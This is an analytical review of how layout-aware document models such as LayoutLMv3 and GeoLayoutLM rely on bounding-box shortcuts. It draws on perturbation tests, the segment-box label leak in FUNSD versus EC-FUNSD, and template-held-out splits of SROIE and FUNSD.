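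To merge boxes, their program goes through the page one box at a time, enlarging each by fixed horizontal and vertical margins. If the enlarged box overlaps one already processed, the program replaces both with a single rectangle that encloses them.

On the swimming club's form, "Valid until:" has the segment box (100, 200, 220, 220) and "14 May 2021" has (300, 200, 430, 220). With a horizontal margin of 50 and a vertical margin of 5, these grow to (50, 195, 270, 225) and (250, 195, 480, 225). They overlap, so both pieces of text get the box (50, 195, 480, 225). If the date of birth occupies heights 160 to 180, its line stays separate with a vertical margin of 5. With a vertical margin of 15, the two lines overlap and the whole block becomes one box.

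On RVL-CDIP, He and colleagues found that vertical merging reduced accuracy more than horizontal merging, although their text is inconsistent about which margin is vertical and which is horizontal. Accuracy fell a little even with both margins at zero, because some of the boxes from character recognition already overlapped.

To move a box, the researchers pick text with "strong" semantics, meaning text that the model labels reliably wherever it appears, and put it in an empty part of the page. The paper describes two ways of measuring this strength. In one, text qualifies if its predicted label stays the same through ten layout changes. In the other, they shuffle all the boxes on a page, run the model 30 times, and count text with fewer errors as stronger.

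Moving a box is a better test of a shortcut than removing the layout input, since the box keeps its size and lands somewhere a box could really be. But moving it can change the right answer, or at least how easily a person could find it. If "Valid until:" moves to the bottom of the club's form, its wording still marks it as a question, but "14 May 2021" now has nothing to its left, so a person might no longer be sure what it answers. He and colleagues wanted their pages to remain solvable and readable for people, but report no test with human readers.

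### Scores on the altered pages

Do-GOOD contains nine altered datasets. The table shows how LayoutLMv3 did on each.

| Dataset | Change | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUNSD-L | Text moved | 90.29 | 84.95 |
| FUNSD-T | Words altered | 90.29 | 86.82 |
| FUNSD-H | 50 forms edited by hand | 90.29 | 73.25 |
| FUNSD-R | 50 other real forms | 90.29 | 57.88 |
| RVL-CDIP-L | Boxes merged | 95.44 | 81.06 |
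| RVL-CDIP-T | Words altered | 95.44 | 89.32 |
| RVL-CDIP-I1 | Photograph placed behind the text | 95.44 | 86.27 or 36.27 |
| RVL-CDIP-I2 | Page image warped | 95.44 | 85.02 |
| DocVQA-T | Words altered | 78.76 | 65.69 |

The paper prints both scores for RVL-CDIP-I1, in different tables. The lower one is probably right, because it appears beside scores of 37.82 and 40.44 for two other training methods, and the text describes those scores as improvements.

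The five models differed far more on moved text than on the original forms:

| Model | Original FUNSD | Text moved | 50 edited forms | 50 other real forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 82.82 | 54.64 | 68.44 | 47.94 |
| LiLT | 88.25 | 68.83 | 72.32 | 57.45 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 89.91 | 81.33 | 72.70 | 62.39 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 90.29 | 84.95 | 73.25 | 57.88 |
| BROS | 88.98 | 84.37 | 74.31 | 60.20 |

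LayoutLM lost 28 points when text moved, while BROS and LayoutLMv3 lost about 5. Merging boxes on RVL-CDIP gave a similar ranking. Accuracy fell from 94.42 to 54.77 for LayoutLM and from 95.68 to 51.20 for LiLT, but only from 90.12 to 80.56 for BROS.

He and colleagues attribute the robustness of BROS and LayoutLMv3 to pre-training on small regions or patches of the page. The way the models encode position may also matter. BROS, LayoutLMv2 and LayoutLMv3 all use the distances between pieces of text, while LayoutLM and LiLT use only each box's coordinates on the page. Moving one item doesn't change the distances among the others. This second explanation is only a guess, because the five models also differ in many other ways.

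These scores are hard to compare because each model's own stability determined which text moved, so the models were tested on different pages. The selection also favours the model, since the text that moves is the text it can label most reliably without help from position. To check whether the selection affected the comparison, He and colleagues ran every model on the pages selected with every other. LayoutLM did worst throughout, and LayoutLMv3 and BROS did well throughout, so the ranking doesn't depend on which model's pages are used, though the size of each fall in score still might.

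### Headers and unlabelled text

Most of LayoutLMv3's loss on moved text came from false positives. The model still found 90.05% of the true entities, but only 80.40% of its predictions were correct. The error rates by label, where "Other" means text that is not a question, an answer or a header, show where the false positives came from.

| Model | Questions and answers wrong (%) | Other text wrong (%) | Headers wrong (%) |
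|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 42.32 | 82.88 | 72.73 |
| LiLT | 13.18 | 54.92 | 59.46 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 1.24 | 81.73 | 95.74 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 4.13 | 45.46 | 100.00 |
| BROS | 1.79 | 43.97 | 100.00 |

The two models with the best overall scores got every header wrong. Their overall scores could still be high because headers are rare. If LayoutLMv3 found 90% of the entities while missing every header, headers were at most 10% of the total.

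He and colleagues conclude that the models identify headers largely by location. That is likely, but people do this too. "Membership details" is a header because it stands above a block of related fields, and a reader could reasonably label it differently if it appeared alone in a bottom corner. These errors are therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than the 100% figure suggests. Stronger evidence is that LayoutLM got 42% of questions and answers wrong on pages whose wording had not changed. Some answers can be recognised only from nearby text, but the other models made far fewer of these errors and had no such trouble on the pages used to test LayoutLM.

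The paper does not give error rates by label for the original forms, so some of the trouble with headers may have existed before anything was moved. It also does not give the number of headers. A rate of 59.46% would match 22 errors in 37, and 95.74% would match 45 in 47. Larger counts would also fit, but if the true counts are as small as these, the differences between models on headers are unreliable.

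### Fifty real forms

To build FUNSD-R, He et al. picked 50 pages from RVL-CDIP that looked different from FUNSD and labelled them by hand. Every model lost between 27 and 35 points on these pages. LayoutLMv3, which had lost only 5 points when text was moved, lost 32 here and scored below LayoutLMv2 and BROS.

So a model that did well on artificially moved text still did worse on real pages with an unfamiliar design. It is impossible to say how much of the loss is due to layout, since the new forms differ in vocabulary, print quality and probably labelling habits as well as page design. All 50 come from RVL-CDIP, the same archive as FUNSD's own forms, so the fall might have been larger on forms from elsewhere. But the researchers chose them for being different, so a random sample from the archive would presumably have been easier.

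FUNSD-H lies between the two. He and colleagues edited 50 existing forms by moving text with weak semantics or by adding related words around text with strong semantics. All five models scored between 68 and 75. LayoutLMv3 lost 17 points, three times its loss on FUNSD-L. One plausible reason is that for FUNSD-H the editors moved text that a model can't easily label from its wording.

### Deep CORAL and Mixup

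If a model has learned position too narrowly, a different training method might help. He and colleagues tried two general-purpose ones on LayoutLMv3.

Deep CORAL compares the network's internal features on two sets of data and penalises differences in how those features vary together. Its added loss is

‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

where C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the features in the two sets and d is the number of features. He and colleagues applied it to the last layer. They do not specify which pages made up the second set.

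Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. The network receives m·x₁ + (1 − m)·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs and m is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and has to predict the same blend of the two labels. Here the blend covered word, layout and image embeddings together.

| Training | Original FUNSD | Text moved | 50 other real forms | RVL-CDIP, boxes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
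| Ordinary | 90.29 | 84.95 | 57.88 | 81.06 |
| Deep CORAL | 90.20 | 83.47 | 58.88 | 76.57 |
| Mixup | 89.28 | 84.23 | 61.19 | 78.70 |

Neither method gave a consistent gain. Mixup recovered 3 of the 32 points lost on the real forms, and both methods helped a little with altered page images, but both did worse than ordinary training on moved text and merged boxes. Mixup may have done worse there because a blend of two position embeddings need not correspond to any place on a page, so it gives the model little practice with boxes in new places.

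Adding altered pages to the training data worked better in some cases. Training LayoutLMv3 on 20 of the 50 real or edited forms improved its results on the other 30. On RVL-CDIP, adding 5,000 pages helped a lot with photographic backgrounds, but scores barely changed for warped images or altered boxes.

### Damaging words and boxes separately

Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) changed boxes and words separately on four datasets in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*. In one test, they shifted each line's box at random in one of four directions or rescaled it slightly. In another, they replaced 10% of the characters. The table gives the points LayoutLMv3 lost, in F1 for the first three datasets and ANLS for DocVQA.

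| Dataset | Boxes shifted | Characters replaced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUNSD | 7.94 | 7.31 | 16.55 |
| CORD | 1.28 | 7.13 | 11.67 |
| SROIE | 0.46 | 20.78 | 23.02 |
| DocVQA | 0.10 | 34.50 | 35.75 |

FUNSD is the only one of the four datasets on which the bounding boxes mattered as much as the words. Much of the evidence for over-reliance on layout comes from FUNSD and its variants, so it may not apply to other datasets.

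The shifts were small, however. Nguyen Tien and Le required the area shared by the old and new boxes to be at least 0.6 of the area they cover together. The box for "Valid until:" is 120 units wide and 20 high. If it moves 30 units sideways, the shared width is 90 and the combined width is 150, which gives exactly 0.6. The box can therefore move sideways by at most a quarter of its width, or up or down by at most 5 units, so it stays on its own line. Shifts this small would hardly affect a receipt model that looked for the total near the bottom of the page. The low figures for CORD and SROIE show that LayoutLMv3 tolerates imprecise boxes on receipts, but the experiment did not test whether it can find a total in an unusual place.

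The DocVQA figure probably overstates how much LayoutLMv3 relies on words. The model answers by copying a span of text from the page, so if the replaced characters include the answer, the model loses credit even when it finds the right span. In one experiment, He and colleagues avoided this by altering only text outside the answers, and scores fell by about 10 points.

On all four datasets, damaging both inputs together reduced performance by more than the sum of the losses from damaging each one alone. On CORD, the separate losses added up to 8.41, while the joint loss was 11.67. This suggests that LayoutLMv3 uses each input partly as a backup for the other. If so, a test that damages only one input will underestimate how much the model uses it.

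Nguyen Tien and Le also used the model's gradients to search for the most harmful shifts. With the minimum overlap raised to 0.9, random shifts lowered LayoutLMv3's score on FUNSD by only 0.54 points, while the shifts found by the search lowered it by 6.50. Random tests can therefore miss weaknesses that a particular small shift would expose.

Sensitivity to random shifts varied widely between models. On FUNSD, LayoutLMv2 lost 18.72 points and ERNIE-Layout, another model with text, layout and image inputs, lost 5.03. GeoLayoutLM lost 1.14, but its test shifted word boxes, which also did less harm to LayoutLMv3. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran a harsher test on EC-FUNSD that added clipping and rotation to the shifts. GeoLayoutLM lost less than a point, while LayoutLMv3 fell from 82.30 to 64.03.

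Do-GOOD's own tests with altered words suggest that LayoutLMv3's small loss on FUNSD-T does not simply come from relying on layout, although a model that ignored the words would also be unaffected by damage to them. He and colleagues altered words in five ways, including substitutes proposed by BERT, deleted characters and look-alike characters. Look-alikes cut LayoutLM's F1 from 82.82 to 56.99, but LayoutLMv3's only from 90.29 to 84.50. LayoutLMv3 was also among the models least affected when text moved, while LayoutLM was fragile in both tests. If the models had simply traded reliance on one input for reliance on the other, those that did well in one test would have done badly in the other.

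### Removing layout from general-purpose models

Large language models normally read text without bounding boxes, so removing layout doesn't create the unfamiliar input that confounds the deletion test on LayoutLMv3. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) filled in 1,777 US government forms with invented values and asked models to extract named fields. They supplied each form as plain text in reading order and, separately, as text with spaces added to keep the columns aligned. They scored models by the percentage of fields that matched exactly.

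| Model | Plain text | Text with columns kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 88.0 | 94.4 |
| InternVL3.5, 1 billion parameters | 53.3 | 71.3 |

The two large commercial models, which date from 2024 and 2025, lost about 3 points without the columns, and the smallest model lost 18. None of them were fine-tuned on these forms, so they could not learn where a particular field usually appears. Plain text in reading order also keeps some of the layout, since a label and its value often stay next to each other. Barzelay and colleagues did not put any values in misleading places, so their scores show that large models can manage with little layout, but not whether a misleading layout would cause errors.

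## Audits of benchmark labels: when the boxes give away the answer

LayoutLMv3 lost three quarters of its score on FUNSD when word boxes replaced segment boxes at test time. The score fell because FUNSD's annotators had drawn one box around each entity, and researchers later gave those boxes to models being tested on finding the entities.

### How equal coordinates mark an entity

Each FUNSD annotation file lists the entities on one form, as *Revising FUNSD dataset for key-value detection in document images* (2020) describes. An entity has a label, a box, a list of words and a list of links to other entities. Each word also has its own smaller box. On FUNSD, LayoutLMv3 gives every word the box of its entity, which researchers call a block.

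Suppose the swimming club's form also asks for an emergency contact, and a member answers on two lines, with "Rosa Lind" above "Mill Lane". An annotator following FUNSD's practice would draw one block around all four words. A character-recognition program would usually return a box for each line.

| Word | Correct tag | Block box | Line box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact: | single-word question | 100, 240, 190, 260 | 100, 240, 190, 260 |
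| Rosa | beginning of answer | 300, 240, 405, 290 | 300, 240, 405, 260 |
| Lind | inside answer | 300, 240, 405, 290 | 300, 240, 405, 260 |
| Mill | inside answer | 300, 240, 405, 290 | 300, 270, 400, 290 |
| Lane | end of answer | 300, 240, 405, 290 | 300, 270, 400, 290 |
| Phone: | single-word question | 100, 300, 170, 320 | 100, 300, 170, 320 |

With block boxes, a model can find the entities by comparing each word's box with the boxes before and after it in the list. A box that differs from both belongs to a single-word entity. A run of identical boxes belongs to one longer entity, which starts at the first box and ends at the last. This rule places every boundary correctly without using the text of the words.

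With line boxes, the same rule splits the answer in two. If an entity counts as correct only when its label and all its words are right, the model has predicted two false entities and missed the true one.

When all the words in a block share the same box, the model still has to decide whether the block is a question or an answer, because the boxes don't show that. But it needs only one label per block, and it can't get an entity wrong by ending it a word too early.

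Jaume and colleagues intended FUNSD for several purposes, including text detection and layout analysis, and *Doc2Graph* (2022) notes that they treated grouping words into entities and labelling those entities as separate tasks. It is reasonable to test labelling on ready-made groups, and it would be unfair to blame the dataset's makers for the problem, which began when researchers compared the scores of models that were given the groups with those of models that had to find them.

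*Doc2Graph* also shows a form on which some answers are labeled "question" and some questions are labeled "header". Mistakes like these tend to lower every model's score, while block boxes raise the scores of the models that use them.

### How much the blocks were worth

Some researchers noticed the problem early. *Knowing Where and What* (2022), which introduced the UTel model, reports FUNSD scores for word boxes and segment boxes in separate tables to keep the comparisons fair. In *FormNetV2*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) objected that block boxes give a model the span of each entity, which is less practical for real applications.

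Lee and colleagues also measured the effect on FUNSD scores. The large version of LayoutLMv3 scored 92.08 with the blocks and 82.53 without them. The large version of its predecessor, LayoutLMv2, which uses word boxes, scored 84.20. On this evidence, LayoutLMv3's eight-point gain over LayoutLMv2 came from the change in boxes. The comparison may be slightly unfair to LayoutLMv3, which was pre-trained entirely with segment boxes. The blocks also made differences between models look smaller. Lee and colleagues' own model, FormNetV2, led LayoutLMv3 by 3.8 points without blocks and only 0.4 with them.

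Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Reading Order Matters* that CORD's receipts have the same fault. They ran a character-recognition program on both FUNSD and CORD, then relabelled the entities by hand as sequences of words on the new layout. LayoutLMv3 scored 78.77 on the new version of FUNSD.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a similar check in *ReLayout* with two character-recognition programs, Microsoft's and PaddleOCR. They fine-tuned each model on the programs' output before testing it, so the models could adapt. The table gives F1 scores on FUNSD.

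| Model | Boxes it uses | Official annotations | Microsoft | PaddleOCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv2 | word | 82.76 | 80.13 | 78.69 |
| ReLayout | word | 84.64 | 83.13 | 82.87 |
| LayoutLMv3 | segment | 90.29 | 81.46 | 80.27 |
| LayoutMask | segment | 92.91 | 73.61 | 71.15 |

LayoutLMv2 is a useful control because it never used the blocks. The 2.6 points it lost with Microsoft's program probably came from misread words and imprecise boxes. LayoutLMv3 lost 8.8 points. If recognition errors hurt both models equally, losing the blocks accounts for about six of those points.

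LayoutMask scored highest with the official annotations and lowest without them. It numbers words from 1 in every segment, so on FUNSD its input marks each boundary twice, by the change of box and by the restart in numbering. When a program splits an answer across two segments, both cues are wrong.

The effect on LayoutLMv3 was smaller on CORD, where its score fell from 96.56 to 94.37 with Microsoft's program. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because most items on a receipt fit on one line, so a line box and a block box are nearly the same.

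### Separating segments from entities

Character recognition misreads some words, misses others and may change the word order. For EC-FUNSD, Zhang and colleagues instead had two annotators revise the original 199 forms by hand, which better isolates the effect of the boxes.

The annotators first revised the layout. They corrected words and boxes, added missing words and removed some illegible ones. They then split every multi-row block into one segment per row and joined segments that were close together. After that, they revised the entities separately, as runs of words. An entity can now cover several segments, and a segment can contain parts of several entities. ROOR later added reading-order links to these same forms.

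The 2026 paper, *Unveiling the Deficiencies of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models*, compares three models on the two versions.

| Task | Model | FUNSD | EC-FUNSD | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity labelling | LayoutLMv3 (base) | 90.85 | 82.30 | 8.55 |
| Entity labelling | LayoutLMv3 (large) | 91.70 | 83.88 | 7.82 |
| Entity labelling | GeoLayoutLM | 91.10 | 83.62 | 7.48 |
| Entity linking | LayoutLMv3 (base) | 69.80 | 67.47 | 2.33 |
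| Entity linking | LayoutLMv3 (large) | 79.37 | 78.14 | 1.23 |
| Entity linking | GeoLayoutLM | 88.06 | 86.18 | 1.88 |

The drops in labelling scores are far too large to be chance. In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that these scores varied by only about 0.2 points across repeated runs of the same model. Linking scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.19 for LayoutLMv3 on FUNSD, so that model's drop of 2.33 in linking is less certain.

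Linking scores probably fell less because models in this task usually receive the correct entities and only have to connect them, so a hint about where an entity ends adds little. Zhang and colleagues argue that shared boxes still hurt linking, because they make a model rely less on what the entities mean.

Other evidence, however, suggests that LayoutLMv3 uses layout too little when linking entities. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *GeoLayoutLM*, show it linking a telephone number to "Fax Number" even though their positions did not fit. When they discarded predicted links that pointed too far up the page, precision on FUNSD rose from 75.82 to 79.87, and recall stayed at 85.45. A model that over-used layout should not have gained so much from such a crude layout rule. LayoutLMv3 may therefore rely too much on boxes to find entities but too little on their positions to link them.

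### Whether EC-FUNSD is simply harder

The eight-point fall could also have occurred without a leak. EC-FUNSD's annotators changed the entities as well as the boxes, and the new entities might be harder for a model to identify.

The entities changed very little, however. EC-FUNSD keeps 8,207 of FUNSD's 8,529 entities and adds 191 new ones. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 96.96 between the two sets, so a system that reproduced FUNSD's entities perfectly would score about 97 on EC-FUNSD. The changed entities can therefore hardly explain more than three points of the fall, and they probably explain less, because the models also trained on the revised entities.

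The models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with word boxes provide better evidence. These models receive no block boxes, so any remaining difference between the datasets must have another cause.

| Model | FUNSD, word boxes | EC-FUNSD, word boxes | Gain from segment boxes on FUNSD | Gain from segment boxes on EC-FUNSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (base) | 81.06 | 79.74 | 9.79 | 2.56 |
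| LayoutLMv3 (large) | 83.23 | 83.25 | 8.47 | 0.63 |
| GeoLayoutLM | 81.70 | 82.38 | 9.40 | 1.24 |

With word boxes, the two datasets are about equally hard. The base LayoutLMv3 does slightly worse on EC-FUNSD, the large one does equally well on both, and GeoLayoutLM does slightly better on EC-FUNSD. The gap of about eight points appears only when the models receive segment boxes, which seems close to decisive evidence that those boxes cause it. EC-FUNSD is harder in that models must find two-line answers without a box drawn around them, as they must in any real document.

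The last column also shows that segment boxes can help somewhat without giving away the answer. The words on a line often belong together, and a model may reasonably use that. In the 2023 study with a real character-recognition program, Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain using LayoutLMv3 with a different output layer, which scored 80.40 with segment boxes and 77.86 with word boxes. However, *Document Understanding for Healthcare Referrals* (2023) reports that LayoutLMv3 did worst on referral documents when it had only segment boxes. Giving it both kinds of box helped with longer entities, such as addresses.

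GeoLayoutLM's fall from 91.10 to 83.62 combines the effect of the boxes with the effect of the missing image, because the model ran without its vision branch on EC-FUNSD. GeoLayoutLM extracts one visual feature per block, and Zhang and colleagues explain in the 2024 version of the paper that some entities in EC-FUNSD have no block from which to take it. They don't report a FUNSD score with the branch off, so the two effects can't be measured separately. The missing image probably matters little, because LayoutLMv3-base fell further with no such change, and GeoLayoutLM with word boxes scored slightly higher on EC-FUNSD without vision than on FUNSD, where the branch was presumably on.

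### A new box at every word

If a model has learned that a new box means a new entity, it should split every entity into single words when each word gets its own box at test time. Zhang and colleagues' results seem to fit this prediction. On FUNSD, the base LayoutLMv3's score fell from 90.85 to 22.75, and the large version's fell from 91.70 to 19.92.

By a rough calculation, a model that started a new entity at every word could match the base model's F1 on FUNSD. Entities there average 2.92 words, so the model would predict 292 entities for every 100 true ones. If 45 of the 100 true entities were single words and the model labeled all of those correctly, precision would be 45/292, or 15%, recall would be 45%, and F1 would be 23. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many entities are single words, so the match could be a coincidence, but 45% is plausible when the average is under three words.

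The models trained on EC-FUNSD kept much more of their score. The base LayoutLMv3 still reached 50.53, the large one 42.48 and GeoLayoutLM 38.04, but they lost between 32 and 46 points. These losses suggest that the link between boxes and entities is weaker in EC-FUNSD but far from gone, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that scores on it are not inflated by the leak. They class only 8% of its entities as complex, meaning that the entity spans several rows or columns and overlaps with others. Most of the rest presumably still fit in one segment, so a change of box still often marks an entity boundary.

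The remaining cue is more defensible, since a character-recognition program would also supply line segments for a real document. But those segments would be less tidy than the ones careful annotators made for EC-FUNSD, so scores on EC-FUNSD may still be somewhat higher than a company would get from its own scans.

Retraining with word boxes recovered most of the loss, so the models could find boundaries in other ways, but learning these was largely unnecessary on FUNSD. This fits Hermann and colleagues' account of how an easily available cue displaces others, except that the cue here is also almost perfectly predictive, which made relying on it the best strategy for FUNSD.

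### Entities that run over several lines

Removing the blocks should hurt two-line answers like "Rosa Lind / Mill Lane" the most. Zhang and colleagues measured recall separately for complex entities.

| Model | FUNSD, all | FUNSD, complex | EC-FUNSD, all | EC-FUNSD, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (base) | 91.18 | 83.97 | 84.05 | 53.29 |
| LayoutLMv3 (large) | 93.76 | 89.10 | 86.65 | 59.53 |
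| GeoLayoutLM | 93.31 | 88.46 | 86.84 | 58.79 |

The models find complex entities almost as reliably as other entities on FUNSD, but they miss more than 40% of them on EC-FUNSD. The FUNSD percentages are consistent with 131, 139 and 138 correct answers out of 156, and a 30-point difference in a sample of that size is well beyond what chance would explain. The two groups of complex entities differ slightly because some of those in EC-FUNSD are paragraphs that FUNSD had divided between two blocks.

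This is probably the paper's most important result for anyone who uses these models. Addresses and paragraphs of remarks often run over several lines, and a benchmark with blocks gives almost no warning that a model will split them. The way the models produce their output makes this worse, because one wrong tag in a long entity is enough to lose all of it.

Complex entities explain only part of the overall fall. They make up 7% of the entities in FUNSD and 8% in EC-FUNSD. If the test forms have similar shares, complex entities account for roughly a third of the fall, and the base LayoutLMv3's recall on the remaining entities fell from about 92 to 87. Recall on these simpler entities perhaps fell because the model can no longer use a change of box to separate neighbouring entities, and sometimes joins them. If it tags "Mill Lane Phone:" as one entity, it misses both the answer "Mill Lane"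 and the question "Phone:".

### Shifted boxes and the case of GeoLayoutLM

In another test, Zhang and colleagues distorted every segment box on the page to imitate a bad scan, whereas Do-GOOD moved only selected pieces of text. Their program first cut segments at random lengths, averaging 10 units, though the paper doesn't specify whether a unit is a word or a character. It then rotated each box by up to 5 degrees and moved its edges by random amounts, with a standard deviation between 5 and 20 pixels.

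These movements are large for the scan of the club's form, where a line of print is 22 pixels high. With a standard deviation of 12 pixels, the top edge of a box would move by more than half the line's height about a third of the time. Nguyen Tien and Le's random shifts kept each box on its own line, which probably explains why LayoutLMv3 lost only 8 points in their test.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on distorted pages, first after training on undistorted pages and again after adversarial fine-tuning on pages with the same kind of distortion. The table gives F1 for entity labelling.

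| Model and dataset | Undistorted | Distorted at test only | Distorted in fine-tuning and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (base), FUNSD | 90.85 | 61.41 | 83.22 |
| LayoutLMv3 (large), FUNSD | 91.70 | 60.67 | 85.58 |
| GeoLayoutLM, FUNSD | 91.10 | 90.12 | 90.53 |
| LayoutLMv3 (base), EC-FUNSD | 82.30 | 64.03 | 77.84 |
| LayoutLMv3 (large), EC-FUNSD | 83.88 | 69.36 | 81.19 |
| GeoLayoutLM, EC-FUNSD | 83.62 | 82.93 | 82.75 |

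The LayoutLMv3 models trained on EC-FUNSD scored eight points lower than those trained on FUNSD on clean pages, but higher on distorted pages. So FUNSD's blocks inflated the models' scores on clean pages and made them less robust to distortion.

The distortion does not remove the leak, because the program moves each segment as a whole and its words still share one box unless a random cut falls between them. LayoutLMv3's drop of nearly 30 points on FUNSD must therefore come from those cuts or from the unfamiliar positions, and the experiment can't separate the two.

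Adversarial fine-tuning recovered most of the loss in labelling but much less in linking. On EC-FUNSD, the base LayoutLMv3's linking score fell from 67.47 to 60.29 with distortion at test time, and adversarial fine-tuning raised it only to 61.39. One likely reason is that linking depends more on the relative positions of entities. Training on distorted pages can't restore that information if the distortion has destroyed it.

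GeoLayoutLM lost less than a point in every version of the test-time distortion. Zhang and colleagues credit its pre-training, which already included layout noise from a procedure that Luo and colleagues call Poisson Line Segmentation. In 90% of the pre-training documents, it split most text lines of two or more words into a random number of pieces, about three for a line of nine words. Luo and colleagues used it for a different reason. They wanted the model to learn about all directions, but whole lines mostly sit above or below one another, so they split lines to create side-by-side pairs of boxes as well.

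This procedure resembles the random cuts in Zhang and colleagues' test, but without rotation or moved edges. It can explain why GeoLayoutLM tolerates a segment cut in the wrong place, but it does not explain well why the model tolerates a box that has shifted onto the next line.

GeoLayoutLM's inputs may offer another explanation. Besides its box, each word has a marker for whether it begins, continues or ends its segment, and a number for the segment's position in the sequence. LayoutLMv3 has only the boxes and a running count of words. If the distortion left GeoLayoutLM's markers mostly intact, the model could still find the segment boundaries on FUNSD however far the boxes moved. The word-box test fits this explanation, since treating each word as its own segment would change every marker, and GeoLayoutLM's labelling score on FUNSD fell to 19.47 in that test.

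Zhang and colleagues suggest that GeoLayoutLM has also learned to prioritize meaning over layout. They cite its linking score, which was slightly lower after adversarial fine-tuning (84.12 on EC-FUNSD) than with distortion at test time only (85.80), as if the model had begun to fit the noise. But its linking score on FUNSD fell from 88.06 to 59.66 when word boxes replaced segment boxes at test time, the largest fall of the three models. The words were the same in both conditions, so the score should have fallen less if the model relied mainly on meaning. Running GeoLayoutLM without its segment markers, or without the line-splitting in pre-training, would help show whether it does, but neither paper tests this.

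### Models outside the audit

All the EC-FUNSD results come from two compact model designs and 199 forms. Zhang and colleagues left out generative models, arguing that such models still did worse at these tasks. They cited a comparison from 2024, two years before their paper appeared.

A generative model that receives plain text can't exploit this leak because it has no coordinates to compare. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested such models on 47 FUNSD forms. It ordered the text by its annotated positions, then gave the models only the text and asked for pairs of field names and values. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters did best when the prompt contained no examples. The models often found a field without recovering its exact value. Recovering the value depends partly on deciding where it ends, information that FUNSD's blocks had already given LayoutLMv3.

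## Tests on templates and publishers held out of training

When a benchmark's training and test sets share a template, a model can rely on position without losing accuracy. Researchers can expose this shortcut by keeping every document that uses a given template out of training, then testing the model on those documents. Unlike pages with artificially moved boxes, these are real pages that a person could read easily. However, a new design usually comes with new wording, so a drop in accuracy may not be due to layout alone.

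### Repeated templates in SROIE and FUNSD

Laatiri and colleagues searched two standard datasets for repeated templates. In SROIE, they grouped receipts by business. The groups ranged from 1 to 76 receipts, and 75% of the official test receipts had a template that also appeared in the training set.

FUNSD's forms have no such convenient label, so the researchers compared the printed questions. For two forms A and B,

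overlap(A, B) = questions that appear on both / questions on whichever form has more.

Suppose the swimming club's renewal form has 10 questions. Two members' copies have an overlap of 1, whatever the members wrote. If the club adds two questions and rewords one, the new version shares 9 of its 12 questions with the old one, an overlap of 0.75. If the club rewords one more, the overlap falls to 8/12, or 0.67. Laatiri and colleagues sorted some forms into templates by hand, tested several thresholds against that sorting and chose 0.7, so the first revision counts as the same template and the second as a new one. By this measure, 8 of the 50 test forms (16%) shared a template with at least one training form.

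The score depends only on wording. If the club rearranged its form and kept every question, the overlap would still be 1, and both versions would go into the same set. This safely keeps near-copies out of the test set, but it also excludes the pages that would be most useful for testing the effect of layout.

Laatiri and colleagues then drew new training and test sets that shared no templates. They fine-tuned 14 models on the old and new sets, averaging each score over four divisions of the training data. On SROIE, the mean F1 of the eight base-size models fell from 94.34 to 85.60.

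The old score of 94.34 was an average over familiar and unfamiliar receipts. If the unfamiliar quarter scored about 85.6, the rest must have scored about 97. The gap between known and unknown shops may therefore be closer to 12 points than 9, provided that the unfamiliar receipts in the old test set were about as hard as those in the new one.

### Text-only models lost more

Text-only models lost more points than models that also use layout, which is evidence against reliance on layout as the cause of the failures. Laatiri and colleagues report average losses on SROIE of 10.5 points for text-only models and 7.5 for models with layout. On FUNSD, the average losses were 3.5 and 0.5. The table shows the base-size models. ALBERT is a compact variant of BERT, and LayoutXLM is a multilingual version of LayoutLMv2.

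| Model | Layout input | SROIE, official | SROIE, re-split | Loss | FUNSD, official | FUNSD, re-split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | 92.47 | 81.00 | 11.47 | 61.03 | 55.25 | 5.78 |
| ALBERT | no | 92.28 | 79.86 | 12.42 | 57.39 | 53.66 | 3.73 |
| RoBERTa | no | 93.90 | 86.05 | 7.85 | 80.64 | 78.71 | 1.93 |
| LayoutLM | yes | 94.57 | 84.80 | 9.77 | 86.07 | 85.88 | 0.19 |
| LiLT | yes | 95.41 | 89.38 | 6.03 | 87.41 | 84.76 | 2.65 |
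| LayoutLMv2 | yes | 96.14 | 87.92 | 8.22 | 88.14 | 88.61 | −0.47 |
| LayoutXLM | yes | 94.75 | 87.99 | 6.76 | 85.57 | 85.51 | 0.06 |
| LayoutLMv3 | yes | 95.11 | 87.86 | 7.25 | 88.81 | 89.07 | −0.26 |

This result shows that layout can help a model on new templates, so relying on it is not always a shortcut. Layout presumably helps because some layout rules hold across shops. For example, most shops print the total to the right of the word "Total".

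The averages probably exaggerate the benefit of layout, though, because two of the three text-only models are weak. It is fairer to compare each layout model with the text model it started from. LayoutLM started from BERT and lost 1.7 points less than BERT on SROIE. LayoutLMv3 started from RoBERTa and lost 0.6 points less than RoBERTa, which could easily be noise. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, with no layout in either, reduced the loss by 3.6 points, so the choice of language model mattered more than whether the model used layout.

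RoBERTa also overtook LayoutLM, going from 0.7 points behind on the official SROIE test to 1.3 points ahead on the re-split one. Someone choosing between them by the official score would have picked the worse model for new shops. LiLT's score dropped the least and was the highest on the re-split test.

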